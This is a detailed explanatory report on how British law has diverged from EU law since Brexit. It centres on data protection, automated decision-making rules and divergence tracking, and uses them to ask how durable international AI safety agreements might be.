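# Regulatory divergence after Brexit and the durability of international AI agreements

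## What Britain left and what it kept

Regulatory divergence is the difference that develops between the laws of states that once followed the same rules. Britain's departure from the European Union (EU), usually called Brexit, is an unusually well-documented case. "Britain" here means the United Kingdom, except where Northern Ireland follows separate rules. EU law is a *shared rulebook*, a body of binding rules that several states apply, with common institutions to interpret and update it. Until the end of 2020, Britain and the EU's members applied the same law on matters ranging from aircraft safety to privacy. Since then, the British Parliament has been free to change the rules Britain kept, and the EU has continued to change its own. Governments and researchers have proposed international agreements on AI safety, and a state might one day leave such an agreement. Britain's experience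 is some evidence of what would follow, though it is hard to say how much of it would apply.

### How the EU's rulebook works

Most treaties are promises between governments. In Britain a treaty changes nothing in the domestic courts until Parliament passes a law to carry it out, and when a government breaks its promise, the complaint normally comes from other governments. EU law reaches further into each state, largely because the member states share a court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A national judge who is unsure what an EU rule means can ask the court, and courts in every member state must follow its answer.

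Two early judgments gave the system its force. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), the Court of Justice held that individuals could rely on certain EU rules directly before national judges, a principle called direct effect. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), it held that EU rules prevail over conflicting national statutes, a principle called supremacy. The judges reasoned that the founding treaty differed from "ordinary international treaties" because the member states had created a community of unlimited duration with its own institutions and had transferred real powers to it (extract reprinted in Pozdnakova, 2013, *Introduction to Studying Courses delivered in English*).

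Britain accepted all this when it joined in 1973, through the European Communities Act 1972. Cowie (2023), in *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023*, a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the test case. In the *Factortame* litigation of 1990, Britain's highest court found that the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 conflicted with EU law and set the Act aside, a startling step for British judges. One of them, Lord Bridge, remarked that any sovereignty Parliament had given up in 1972 was "entirely voluntary". Parliament had accepted the limit on its sovereignty by statute, so it could also remove it by statute.

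EU legislation comes mainly in two forms, regulations and directives. EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments*, a page of the EU's official law database, defines a regulation as binding in full and directly applicable in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through national law it writes itself.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, sets the conditions on which organisations may collect, use and pass on personal data, and gives people rights over data about themselves. Personal data means any information relating to a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so a staff number can qualify as well as a name. Biometric data is personal data that technical processing derives from a person's body or behaviour and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A photograph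 of a face does not count by itself, but the numerical template that recognition software computes from it does. Organisations that use biometric data to identify people must meet stricter conditions. Police forces work under a separate text, the Law Enforcement Directive, which Britain wrote into its Data Protection Act 2018, so the legal rules for a face-scanning camera depend partly on who is running it.

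National data protection authorities, rather than a central EU regulator, enforce the GDPR against companies. Each member state has its own authority, and the GDPR requires these authorities to cooperate. One of them takes the lead on a company that operates in several countries, and the others may object to its draft decisions. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, issues a binding decision.

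EU law also keeps changing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes new laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member governments vote, amend and adopt them. Barnard and Reland (2026), in *Brexit and Regulation*, count 431 legislative proposals from the 2019–2024 Commission. In the many fields where a majority of governments suffices, a new regulation takes effect even in a state that voted against it, whereas a party to an ordinary treaty generally has to consent to each change. A state that leaves the EU therefore leaves both the existing EU rules and later changes to them, and the two losses can affect the state's law quite differently.

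### From the referendum to assimilated law

On 23 June 2016 more than 17 million people voted to leave the EU, according to the explanatory notes to the *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023*. The Leave campaign promised to "take back control", but Barnard and Reland find almost no detailed discussion at the time of which EU laws Britain should drop. One Leave briefing on the costs of EU regulation named only one law to scrap, a directive on clinical trials.

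Theresa May, who became prime minister after the vote, decided that Britain would also have to leave the single market, the area in which goods, services, money and people move freely under common rules. Staying in would have meant obeying rules without a vote on them. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are in roughly that position. They are outside the EU, but the GDPR applies directly in all three (Celeste, Costello and colleagues, *Data Protection and Digital Sovereignty Post-Brexit*, 2023). May later proposed keeping EU rules for goods alone, and two senior ministers resigned in protest. One of them, Boris Johnson, later replaced May and chose regulatory freedom, accepting new trade barriers as a result.

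Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020. During a transition period that ran until 11pm on 31 December 2020, it had to follow nearly all EU law but no longer had a vote. On 30 December, Britain and the EU signed the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed their trade since. The agreement is much closer to an ordinary treaty than EU membership was. The Court of Justice has no power to enforce its key parts in Britain, so each side relies on dispute procedures and, as a last resort, retaliation. For instance, if Britain cut labour or environmental protections in a way that distorted trade, the EU could respond with tariffs.

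Cancelling EU law outright would have left large gaps in British law, because thousands of rules existed only as EU law or depended on it. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 avoided this by keeping those rules in domestic law. Section 2 preserved British laws that carried out EU obligations, section 3 converted EU regulations and decisions into domestic law, and section 4 preserved most of the remaining rights that people could already enforce in court. Section 3 turned the EU's GDPR into the "UK GDPR", while section 2 covered the British provisions on police data. The Act also gave ministers a temporary power to correct text that no longer made sense, such as references to EU agencies that no longer had a role in Britain.

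The result was called retained EU law. It preserved the rules as they stood on 31 December 2020, and the 2018 Act did not require Britain to follow later EU amendments. Even the supremacy of EU law survived in a reduced form. A converted EU regulation still overrode British statutes from before 2021, but newer statutes could override it.

The government meant this arrangement to be temporary, and in September 2022 it introduced a bill under which most retained EU law would have lapsed automatically at the end of 2023 unless ministers acted to save it. The bill exempted Acts of Parliament but not converted EU regulations, so the UK GDPR would also have lapsed by default.

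One problem with the plan was that nobody knew how much law it covered. The UK government's catalogue, the *Retained EU law and assimilated law dashboard* (2022), opened with 2,417 items. When MPs first voted on the bill, by Cowie's account, it still lacked more than half of the legislation it would list a year later. Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's most senior legal official, warned that a law could expire simply because someone had overlooked it. Businesses also strongly opposed the plan, since they could not tell which rules would apply to them in a year's time.

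In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, dropped the automatic expiry. She complained to Parliament that the work had turned into an exercise in keeping EU laws to avoid legal risk, at the expense of reform. Ministers replaced the blanket deadline with a list of 587 instruments to revoke and kept the rest. Barnard and Reland judge that most of the listed instruments were obsolete.

The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act became law on 29 June 2023 in that reduced form. From 1 January 2024 it ended what remained of the supremacy of EU law, stopped judges from using the EU's general principles (such as the protection of fundamental rights) to interpret the retained texts, and renamed those texts *assimilated law*. The wording stayed the same, but British judges now read it much as they would any other British legislation, so identical sentences in the EU and British versions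 could come to mean different things. Ministers also gained wide powers to revoke or rewrite assimilated law by regulation. Most of these powers expired on 23 June 2026, but a narrower power to update the law for changes in technology or science has no end date.

How much of the copied law has Britain actually changed? The Department for Business and Trade's *Assimilated Law Parliamentary Report June 2025* (2026) gives the position at 23 December 2025:

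| Status | Instruments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4,350 | about 63% |
| Repealed | 1,597 | about 23% |
| Amended | 848 | about 12% |
| Expired | 76 | about 1% |
| Replaced | 51 | under 1% |
| Still to confirm | 3 | under 1% |
| Total | 6,925 | 100% |

These figures probably exaggerate the change. Barnard and Reland went through the reformed items and found that most were either no longer relevant to Britain, like the rules on the EU's fishing agreement with the Solomon Islands, or had received only technical edits. But the table also understates the gap with the EU, because an instrument can be listed as "unchanged" while the EU rewrites its own version of the same law. The government last updated the dashboard in July 2026, with the total at 6,921, and has stopped tracking assimilated law.

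### The balance sheet of exit

Britain first lost its formal say in EU rules, when its ministers left the Council and British members left the European Parliament. That loss matters again now that the Labour government has chosen to move closer to the EU in some sectors. In 2026 it was negotiating agreements on food and plant health, electricity and carbon permits that would require Britain to follow EU rules as they change. Barnard and Reland expect Britain to get a part in preparatory consultations in return, but no vote.

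The Court of Justice lost most of its authority in Britain. Its judgments from 2021 onwards do not bind British courts, which may still take them into account. Its earlier judgments continued to bind the lower courts under the 2018 Act, but the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal gained the freedom to depart from them. EU law also has nearly the same force as before wherever the withdrawal agreement applies it. A major example is Northern Ireland, which remains subject to more than 350 EU acts, mostly on goods, and to their amendments, in order to keep the Irish land border open.

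Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lost its seat on the European Data Protection Board. It can still talk to the other regulators, but it has no vote on the board's guidance or binding rulings, and a company operating in both Britain and the EU may now face two separate investigations over the same conduct. Britain also became a "third country" under the GDPR, so personal data can flow there freely only while the European Commission considers British protection adequate.

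The 2018 Act also left out the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which contains an explicit right to the protection of personal data. Santatzoglou and Tzanou, in a chapter that Celeste and colleagues summarise, regret that Britain no longer has this fundamental right. People in Britain can still enforce their rights under the UK GDPR, but these are statutory rights that Parliament can cut back by an ordinary majority.

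Britain kept some protections because they had never come from the EU. It remains a member of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that is older than the EU and based in Strasbourg. The Council's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, protects respect for private life, among other rights. The European Court of Human Rights, a different body from the Luxembourg court, hears complaints from individuals who say that a state has violated the Convention, and the Human Rights Act 1998 lets British judges apply Convention rights directly. The remedy is weaker than the one in *Factortame*, because British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it.

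The Council of Europe also produced Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty that binds Britain and every EU state. Where British and EU privacy law still look alike, part of the reason may be that both sides remain bound by these older treaties. A state that left an AI agreement might have no similar treaties still binding it, which complicates any lesson from Brexit.

### What it means for an agreement to last

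An agreement can be durable in three senses. It can survive a member's departure, as the Paris Agreement on climate change did when the United States left in November 2020. The remaining members can keep complying, as the 27 other EU states did with the GDPR after Britain left. The departing member can also stay within the old limits, which Japan did not do after leaving the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019. Its whalers resumed commercial hunting the next day. The commission continued without Japan, so an agreement can be durable in one sense but not in another.

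When Britain left the EU, its data protection law almost automatically met the test for a departing state's conduct, because Parliament had copied the EU's text. The important questions are how far the two laws have diverged since, and what kept them close where they stayed similar. A further question is whether the same forces, given the wider record of states leaving treaties, would keep an international AI safety agreement durable in each of these senses after a member left.

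## What counts as regulatory divergence

Regulatory divergence, strictly defined, is a difference between two jurisdictions' rules on the same matter that has appeared since a baseline date. For Britain and the EU, the natural baseline is 31 December 2020, the last day on which both applied the same EU texts. Older differences, such as driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France, are not divergence.

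Either side can cause divergence. In *active divergence*, the leaver changes its rules and the remaining members do not. Britain did this when it banned the export of live animals for fattening or slaughter. Barnard and Reland note that EU law does not let a member state impose such a ban. In *passive divergence*, the remaining members change their rules and the leaver does not follow. The EU now requires electronic devices to use USB-C chargers. Britain opened a consultation on a matching rule in October 2024 but had not published its response by February 2026.

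Some differences fit neither description well, because leaving the EU forced Britain to write new rules but let ministers choose their content. Barnard and Reland call this obligatory divergence. For example, Britain could no longer apply the EU's farm subsidy scheme, so it had to write its own, and in England it chose to pay farmers for environmental work rather than for the amount of land they farmed. Immigration, fisheries and trade policy also belong here, and Barnard and Reland find more significant change in this group than in the law that Britain copied.

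It also matters where the divergence occurs. Legislatures may change a law, or courts may reinterpret it without any change to the text. Regulators may enforce similar laws differently, as when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision in April 2023 and the European Commission approved it the following month. The CMA approved a revised version of the deal that October. Firms may also behave the same way under different laws, or differently under identical ones.

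### Alignment and convergence

The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, defines *dynamic alignment* as one party's commitment to keep its rules updated in line with another's. Under static alignment, a party matches the rules only as they stood on a particular date, such as the day of signing. The 2018 Withdrawal Act produced something like static alignment, except that Britain had no obligation to preserve it.

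*Voluntary alignment* means choosing to copy the other side's rules, with no duty to continue and no outside supervision. *UK-EU alignment and divergence* (2026), a set of sector studies from UK in Changing Europe, a research group based at King's College London, distinguishes between copying the letter of a law, by reproducing its provisions, and copying only its spirit, by seeking a similar outcome through a state's own legislation. *Convergence*, the loosest term, means that rules become more similar without any formal alignment, through changes by either side.

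On 20 November 2026 Britain and the EU announced that they had settled two of the agreements under negotiation, on food and plant health and on carbon permits, both based on dynamic alignment. *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026) explains that, under the draft texts, the EU may take "appropriate temporary measures" if Britain does not agree to adopt a new EU rule within the agreements' scope. Independent arbitrators settle disputes, but the Court of Justice has a role in interpreting any question of EU law. Either side may end the agreements, though a side that ends the food agreement within ten years must generally pay the other's costs of rebuilding border checks.

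Witnesses told the inquiry behind the House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment* (2026) that the food agreement alone might bring at least 780 pieces of EU law a year, counting technical measures. Britain already has similar duties to follow changing rules from outside the EU. For example, it follows some rules of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, through ambulatory references, which are provisions in British law that refer to the current version of an international rule.

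Voluntary alignment has proved difficult. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers copy EU product rules without a new Act of Parliament, but Barnard and Reland found that by spring 2026 ministers had used it to follow the EU only once, on noise testing for outdoor equipment. Copying rules this way only prevents new differences from accumulating. It doesn't remove border checks, because the EU grants easier access only to states with a binding duty to follow its rules.

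### How the Divergence Tracker counts cases

The British government has never systematically monitored passive divergence. Much of what is known about the overall pattern comes from UK in a Changing Europe's Divergence Tracker, which its researcher Joël Reland has compiled in regular editions since 2021. Each entry describes a development and assesses its likely impact. According to Barnard and Reland, the tracker includes a plan if it would meaningfully alter policy in its area, so every count depends on the compiler's judgement.

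The July 2025 edition of the *UK-EU Regulatory Divergence Tracker* (Reland, 2025) attracted attention because it showed a sudden turn towards the EU, with 21 cases of alignment, up from four in the previous edition. The sixteenth edition (Reland, 2026) covers the first three months of 2026 and uses slightly different categories.

| Period covered | Alignment | Convergence | Active divergence | Passive divergence | Managed divergence |
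|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to June 2025 | 21 | no separate category | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 11 | no separate category |

"Managed divergence" covers steps to deal with the effects of existing differences, such as a tribunal ruling on Britain's ban on sand eel fishing.

Government policy had changed, so the jump from four to 21 is real, but the number deserves some caution. The July 2025 edition covered nine months, compared with six for the previous one, and its contents page lists only 18 entries under alignment. Six of those came out of a single summit, most of them as promises to negotiate. The category was also broad. *The UK-EU realignment is underway* (Reland, 2025), an article published that month, described alignment simply as British and EU regulations moving closer, which would include everything the 2026 edition files under convergence.

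Alignment and convergence cases together rose from about 2.3 a month in the earlier period to 3.7 in the later one, so alignment did not collapse, even though the column can give that impression. Active divergence also rose, from 1.7 cases a month to 3, and passive divergence from 1.3 to 3.7. The rates most likely all rose because an edition covering a shorter period has room for smaller items.

Entries also differ greatly in importance. One alignment case in the 2026 edition is the list of 76 EU food and farming laws that Britain intended to follow under the new agreement, while one case of active divergence is the removal of the limit on contactless card payments. Some entries concern laws in force and others only proposals. Of the 122 plans for divergence that the Tracker recorded under Conservative governments from 2021 to 2024, ministers carried out very few.

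The Tracker's count of new cases also does not show the total gap since 2020, because it records only the changes in each period. Adding up the entries over the years would count the same subject several times, and gaps can close again. England relaxed its rules on gene-edited crops first, but the EU is now planning a similar reform, and under the food agreement Britain may have to adopt the EU's version.

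The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without Brexit. Had Britain stayed, most new EU law would have applied to it, so most passive divergence would not exist. But British ministers would also have voted on those laws and might have softened some. Some active changes would also have been lawful inside the EU. Much EU employment law sets only minimum standards that members may exceed, so the stronger rules on collective redundancies in Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 would have been allowed.

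### The record after five years

In February 2026, UK in a Changing Europe's specialists reviewed the first five years and found clear divergence in two sectors, financial services and AI. In finance, both Conservative and Labour governments loosened rules to compete with the EU. Britain delayed a set of international bank-capital rules by a year, in line with the United States, and its financial regulator proposed to stop publicly naming firms that bet heavily on falling share prices. On AI, Britain asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, while the EU passed a single binding law.

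The EU made a new AI law and Britain did not follow, which is passive divergence by definition. But ministers held back deliberately, because they thought the technology was moving too quickly for fixed legislation. So "passive" describes which side changed the rules, whether or not the other side's inaction was deliberate.

Elsewhere the specialists found little active change. Plans for radical data protection reform shrank to modest amendments. Britain kept its limits on working hours and vacuum cleaner power, both favourite targets of Leave campaigners. Medicines were a mixed case. Britain set out to approve new drugs faster than the EU, but approvals slowed markedly at first because the national regulator could not keep up with its extra work.

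The EU, meanwhile, has kept legislating. By Barnard and Reland's count, it has restricted 13 chemical substances since Britain left and classified another 38 as of very high concern, and Great Britain has not matched either step. New EU rules also cover the repairability of goods, reusable packaging and the software that manages workers on platforms such as Uber. A product safety regulation requires every company selling into the EU to have a contact point there, which costs about €150 per product per year, and many small British exporters have found they can't afford it.

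Early in 2026 Britain also stopped automatically requiring its chemicals regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to consider each new EU opinion on a substance's hazards. Reland reasonably counts this as active divergence, since Britain changed its own procedure. The main effect of the change, however, may be to make passive divergence more likely.

### Why Britain changed so little

UK in a Changing Europe attributes the shortage of active divergence mainly to the cost of complying with two sets of rules. A British manufacturer that sells at home and in the EU must satisfy both, so lighter British rules may save it nothing and can add a second approval process. The scale of the trade makes this plausible. In its reply to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *UK-EU relations a decade on* (2026), the government reported that the EU accounted for 45% of British trade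 in 2025 and that more than 91,000 firms exported goods there.

The UKCA mark is Britain's replacement for the CE mark, which manufacturers put on goods to declare that they meet EU rules. The government planned to make the UKCA mark compulsory from January 2022. Only one British body could approve heat emitters, such as radiators, and it faced the equivalent of 64 years of work in seven months. Foreign firms might not have bothered to seek approval for the smaller British market. After several delays, ministers decided in July 2023 to accept the CE mark indefinitely for most goods.

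If cost explains where Britain diverges, Britain should diverge least in traded goods and most where following EU rules brings little access to the EU market. Finance fits this well, because the EU has granted British financial firms little access even though British and EU rules started out the same. Cost explains passive divergence much less well. Ministers mostly did not copy new EU product rules, even though this puts the same double burden on the same exporters as changing British rules would.

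Barnard and Reland offer a rival explanation for why the government did little to repeal old rules or copy new ones, which is that it lacked the capacity. The civil service grew by 65,000 people, or 17%, in the five years after the referendum, and was still overloaded. In the division that regulates chemicals, training took up a quarter of staff time in 2021–22. The change of government in 2024 provides a rough test of this explanation. The Conservatives wanted to diverge and Labour wanted to align, but both delivered only a small part of what they announced. Labour had been in office for less than two years when Reland compiled the 2026 edition, so the comparison is only suggestive.

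The trade agreement may well have discouraged Britain from repealing EU rules, though such an effect would be hard to detect. Its "level playing field" terms let the EU respond to weaker labour or environmental protections with tariffs. Article 411 also allows "rebalancing" measures when one side raises its standards, the other does not, and the difference materially affects trade or investment. But most product safety and data protection rules fall outside these terms, and Britain barely changed those either. Britain has also not kept pace with the EU's new environmental laws, despite Article 411. The environment chapter of the February 2026 review treats retaliation under the article as a future possibility that "may seem unlikely now".

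British voters have shown little support for weaker protections. When governments changed social or environmental rules, they often tightened them, for example by banning single-use vapes and strengthening the rights of workers on zero-hours contracts. These examples are good evidence about the direction of social and environmental changes, but weaker evidence about technical product rules, on which few people have any opinion.

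General support for the EU is weaker evidence still. UK in Changing Europe's *Ten years on* (2026) reports that an average of 60% of those polled in 2026 favoured rejoining. That majority dates only from late 2022, so it cannot explain why ministers delivered so little in 2021. Governments' preferences can also differ from voters'. The same research group notes that the Conservatives and Reform, a right-wing party, promise to scrap Labour's new agreements with the EU.

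### Four hard cases

Classifying a case requires asking who changed their rules, whether a gap already existed, where any remaining gap lies, and whether anyone has a duty to close it.

A country that has left the EU may later copy an EU law in its own words. The EU adopted its Digital Markets Act, which restrains anti-competitive conduct by the largest technology companies, in 2022, and Britain passed a similar statute, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, in 2024. There was passive divergence for about two years, until Parliament narrowed the gap through voluntary alignment with the spirit of the EU law. The different wording still leaves some gap between the texts, and differences in enforcement can reopen the part that Parliament closed. In a single quarter in early 2026, Reland classified two of the CMA's actions under the British statute in opposite ways. The CMA's proposed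 changes to Google's search engine counted as convergence, because they address the same concerns as the Commission's investigation. Its handling of app stores counted as active divergence, because it had accepted fairly loose commitments from Apple and Google, while the Commission had fined Apple €500 million and demanded changes.

Passive divergence can leave the leaver with the stricter rule, although the word "passive" tends to suggest a leaver falling behind. If the EU relaxed its limit on weekly working hours and Britain kept its inherited limit, the EU's change would make the two laws differ for the first time.

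Divergence shrinks when the EU weakens a law that Britain never had. The EU's "omnibus" package does this to several green laws that it passed after Britain left and that Britain did not copy. Reland lists the package under alignment in the July 2025 edition, but "convergence" is more exact, since Britain did nothing and the two sides made no agreement. The EU's recent efforts to lighten its AI Act also push towards convergence.

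Court decisions are harder to classify because the law can diverge while both sides keep the same text. If the Court of Justice reinterprets a provision and British judges keep the old reading, the EU side has moved and the divergence is passive. If the UK Supreme Court departs from an old Court of Justice judgment that EU courts still follow, the divergence is active, even if Parliament has not changed the text. If no court had settled the point before 2021 and EU and British courts later disagree, there was no common reading to depart from. This can still be called divergence because the text is shared, but it makes little sense to ask which side moved.

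A duty to copy legislation would not close a gap of this kind. Peers (2026), in *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations*, therefore takes dynamic alignment to mean matching developments in case law as well as in legislation. Gaps in interpretation may also take a long time to appear. Katherine Apps, a barrister quoted in the Law Gazette, points out that people may have gained rights, such as pension rights, under the old EU framework and will bring claims only in the future. Neither Tracker edition lists a case in which courts read a shared text differently, so a count based on them could miss this kind of divergence altogether.

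In the last case, firms follow the stricter rule in both places. British carmakers have kept to the EU's updated safety and emissions-testing rules because they want to sell in the EU, although British law does not require it. This is passive divergence in the text of the law but not in the carmakers' conduct. Their compliance does not count as voluntary alignment by Britain, because the state has done nothing and its regulators cannot enforce a rule that is absent from British law.

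Carmakers may not be typical. A company that sells only in Britain can ignore the stricter rule, and a foreign company can send Britain goods it can no longer sell in the EU. Other firms leave the stricter market. When the EU's product safety regulation took effect in Northern Ireland in late 2024, some businesses in Great Britain stopped supplying customers there.

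## Data protection law since Brexit

Data protection offers the clearest comparison of UK and EU rules since Brexit because both sides started with almost the same text. When ministers adapted the GDPR for domestic use, they removed the procedure by which European regulators decide cases together, but kept the principles, the rights of individuals and the top fine of 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

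### From the 2021 plans to the 2025 Act

In June 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative MPs advised the government to replace the UK GDPR. That September the government published a consultation, *Data: a new direction*, on whether to remove Article 22, which restricts decisions made by computer alone, and whether to charge people who ask to see their data. Most of those who responded on Article 22 opposed removing it. Ministers dropped both ideas in June 2022.

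The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which the government introduced the following month, was milder but still went some way from the EU text. Information would have counted as personal data only if the organisation holding it, or someone likely to obtain it, could reasonably identify the person. Senior managers would have replaced independent data protection officers, and ministers could have set priorities for the regulator. The government paused the bill in September 2022 and brought back a lightly revised version in March 2023. The House of Lords was still considering it when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the 2024 general election, and the bill fell.

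Labour introduced its own bill in October 2024. It dropped the Conservatives' proposals to redefine personal data, end the requirement for data protection officers and let ministers set priorities for the regulator. It kept their plans for automated decisions, transfers of data abroad, a restructured regulator and a new legal ground for processing data called recognised legitimate interests. Both governments wanted to keep the EU's approval for free data flows, which gave them a reason to be careful about departing from EU rules.

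The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025, but most of its data protection rules took effect only on 5 February 2026 (DLA Piper, *UK*, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office gave 19 June 2026 as the start date for a new duty on organisations to have a complaints procedure, and said some changes to its own governance would come later (*Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act*, 2026). British organisations therefore worked under nearly the 2021 text for five years.

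### The old and new rules side by side

| Matter | Common rule in 2021 | British rule now | EU rule now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions by computer alone | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Lawful with safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data | As in 2021, and case law extends it to some credit scores |
| Legitimate interests | The organisation weighs its interest against the person's | No weighing for five listed purposes | As in 2021 |
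| Access requests | Full answer unless the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | Same, but the search need only be reasonable and proportionate | As in 2021, and case law lets organisations refuse some first requests |
| Sending data abroad | Protection there must be essentially equivalent | Protection there must not be materially lower | As in 2021 |
| Regulator | One independent authority per state | A single commissioner gives way to an Information Commission with a board | National authorities that decide cross-border cases together |

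Legitimate interests are one of the six legal grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. Under the common rule, an organisation relying on this ground must check that the person's interests do not outweigh its own. The 2025 Act removes that check for five purposes: giving a public body data it requests to do its job, national security and defence, emergencies, crime, and protecting vulnerable people. For example, a housing charity that warns the council about a tenant at risk no longer has to weigh the tenant's privacy against its reasons, though the disclosure must still be necessary. In most such cases the weighing would probably have favoured disclosure anyway. According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which is written for employers, the practical impact on them is likely to be limited.

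The Data (Use and Access) Act requires organisations to make only reasonable searches when they answer access requests, which mostly confirms what British judges had already decided. Mondaq's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* notes that Parliament backdated this rule to 1 January 2024. The backdating closed a possible gap, because British law lost the EU's general principles, including proportionality, on that day. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines are stricter and recognise no general limit on the effort an organisation must make.

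But the EU has also given organisations more room. On 19 March 2026, in *Brillen Rottler*, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation may refuse even a person's first request as excessive. DLA Piper's *Data subject access and opposition rights* summarises the judgment as allowing refusal of abusive requests. Unlike the changes to British law, which eased the search for data, the ruling makes it easier to question a person's motive for asking.

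The effect of the new transfer test is harder to judge. Before 2026, ministers could approve a foreign country for free data flows only if they found its protection essentially equivalent to Britain's. Now the country's standard must not be "materially lower" than Britain's, and ministers may also consider whether easier transfers would be desirable. The new wording sounds weaker, but it is not obvious which country would pass one test and fail the other. Britain's first two new approvals after Brexit, for South Korea and the United States, both followed an EU approval of the same country. The gap with the EU would be bigger if Britain approved a country that the EU had rejected.

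The new regulator, the Information Commission, will have a chair, a chief executive and other board members instead of a single commissioner, and it must consider innovation and competition as well as privacy. Because Labour dropped the ministerial priorities, this looks more like a reorganisation than a loss of independence.

### A loan refused by an algorithm

Suppose a bank refuses an online application for a small loan within seconds. Its software has checked the applicant's income, repayment history and credit score, and no employee has seen the file.

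Article 22 of the GDPR applies in an EU country because the preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant effect. The older British wording, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, was nearly the same. The bank may let the software decide only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. Necessity is difficult to show because, under the regulators' guidelines, the bank must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. A cautious bank therefore asks for consent. The bank must also let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

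The agency that supplied the credit score may also have duties. In one of its December 2023 judgments in *SCHUFA*, about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score automatically is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that the customer is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the process used their data. From 20 November 2026, member states also had to apply a new consumer credit directive, which adds a separate right to human review.

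A British bank now needs an ordinary legal ground, most likely its legitimate interest in lending prudently, instead of one of the three exceptions. It must also provide safeguards by telling the applicant about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the shift as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The old restrictions still apply, in modified form, to sensitive data. If the software used payments to a cancer clinic as a sign of poor health, the bank would need explicit consent or a narrow public-interest justification.

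The British bank also cannot avoid the safeguards by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. European regulators' guidelines already treated decisions with only token human review as solely automated. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful, so the test could change without another Act.

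A refused applicant can ask for a human to review the decision in both the EU and the UK. However, an EU bank must justify the automation before using it, while a British applicant has to object after the refusal, and some will not bother. The UK change therefore probably leaves more decisions to software. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before February 2026, so it is too early to measure the effect.

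### Divergence without new text

The 2025 Act did not cause all of the gap. When hackers stole the data of more than 400,000 British Airways customers in 2018, the British regulator investigated on behalf of all the EU authorities. Those authorities approved the regulator's £20 million fine in October 2020, and one decision dealt with the whole case.

Since Brexit, British and EU regulators have investigated companies separately, as they did with TikTok in 2023. In April the British regulator fined the company £12.7 million for using the data of children under 13 without parental consent. In September the Irish regulator, acting for the EU, fined it €345 million over the privacy settings of children's accounts, after the European Data Protection Board had settled a dispute among the national authorities. The two cases covered different periods and different faults, so the sizes of the fines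 are weak evidence of which regulator was tougher. The EU has since adopted deadlines, which apply from 2027, to speed up its joint cases, in which Britain has no part.

The British regulator has also developed its own enforcement style. Since June 2022 it has mostly reprimanded public bodies rather than fining them heavily, arguing that fines take money from the public services that victims use. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published the details of its entire workforce, which put officers in danger. The regulator fined it £750,000 and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without this approach.

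The British regulator's leniency towards public bodies isn't a clear case of divergence, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether its public bodies can be fined, and Germany largely exempts its own. Total fines are also a poor measure of divergence, since many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland and therefore face the Irish regulator. The more durable difference is that no other authority can now object if the British regulator is too lenient.

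UK data protection law could also diverge through the courts, but two decisions of the Court of Appeal in London suggest that British judges have no settled wish to depart from EU case law.

Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, complained to the regulator that the payments company Wise had not given him all his data. The regulator concluded that Wise had probably complied and took the matter no further. Delo argued that it had to decide every complaint on its merits. The Court of Appeal disagreed in October 2023. It held that the regulator must handle a complaint, investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome, but has broad discretion over how much to investigate.

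In December 2023, in another *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that national courts must be able to fully review a regulator's decision on a complaint. This appears to conflict with the approach of British courts, which mainly check whether the regulator acted lawfully and rationally. However, the British judges had ruled two months earlier, so they were not rejecting the EU judgment. In September 2024 the Court of Justice added that a regulator need not penalise every breach, which brought the two positions somewhat closer.

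*Farley v Paymaster* is better evidence, because the judges considered EU rulings that did not bind them. In 2019 a pension administrator posted the benefit statements of hundreds of Sussex police officers to out-of-date addresses. Few of the more than 400 claimants could show that a stranger had opened the envelope, and the High Court threw out nearly all the claims. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal revived them, holding that the claimants did not have to prove that anyone had read the letters. It also followed a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice, *Österreichische Post*, under which harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness to be compensated, although a claimant's fear of misuse must be well founded. The judges saw no good reason to interpret the same provision differently.

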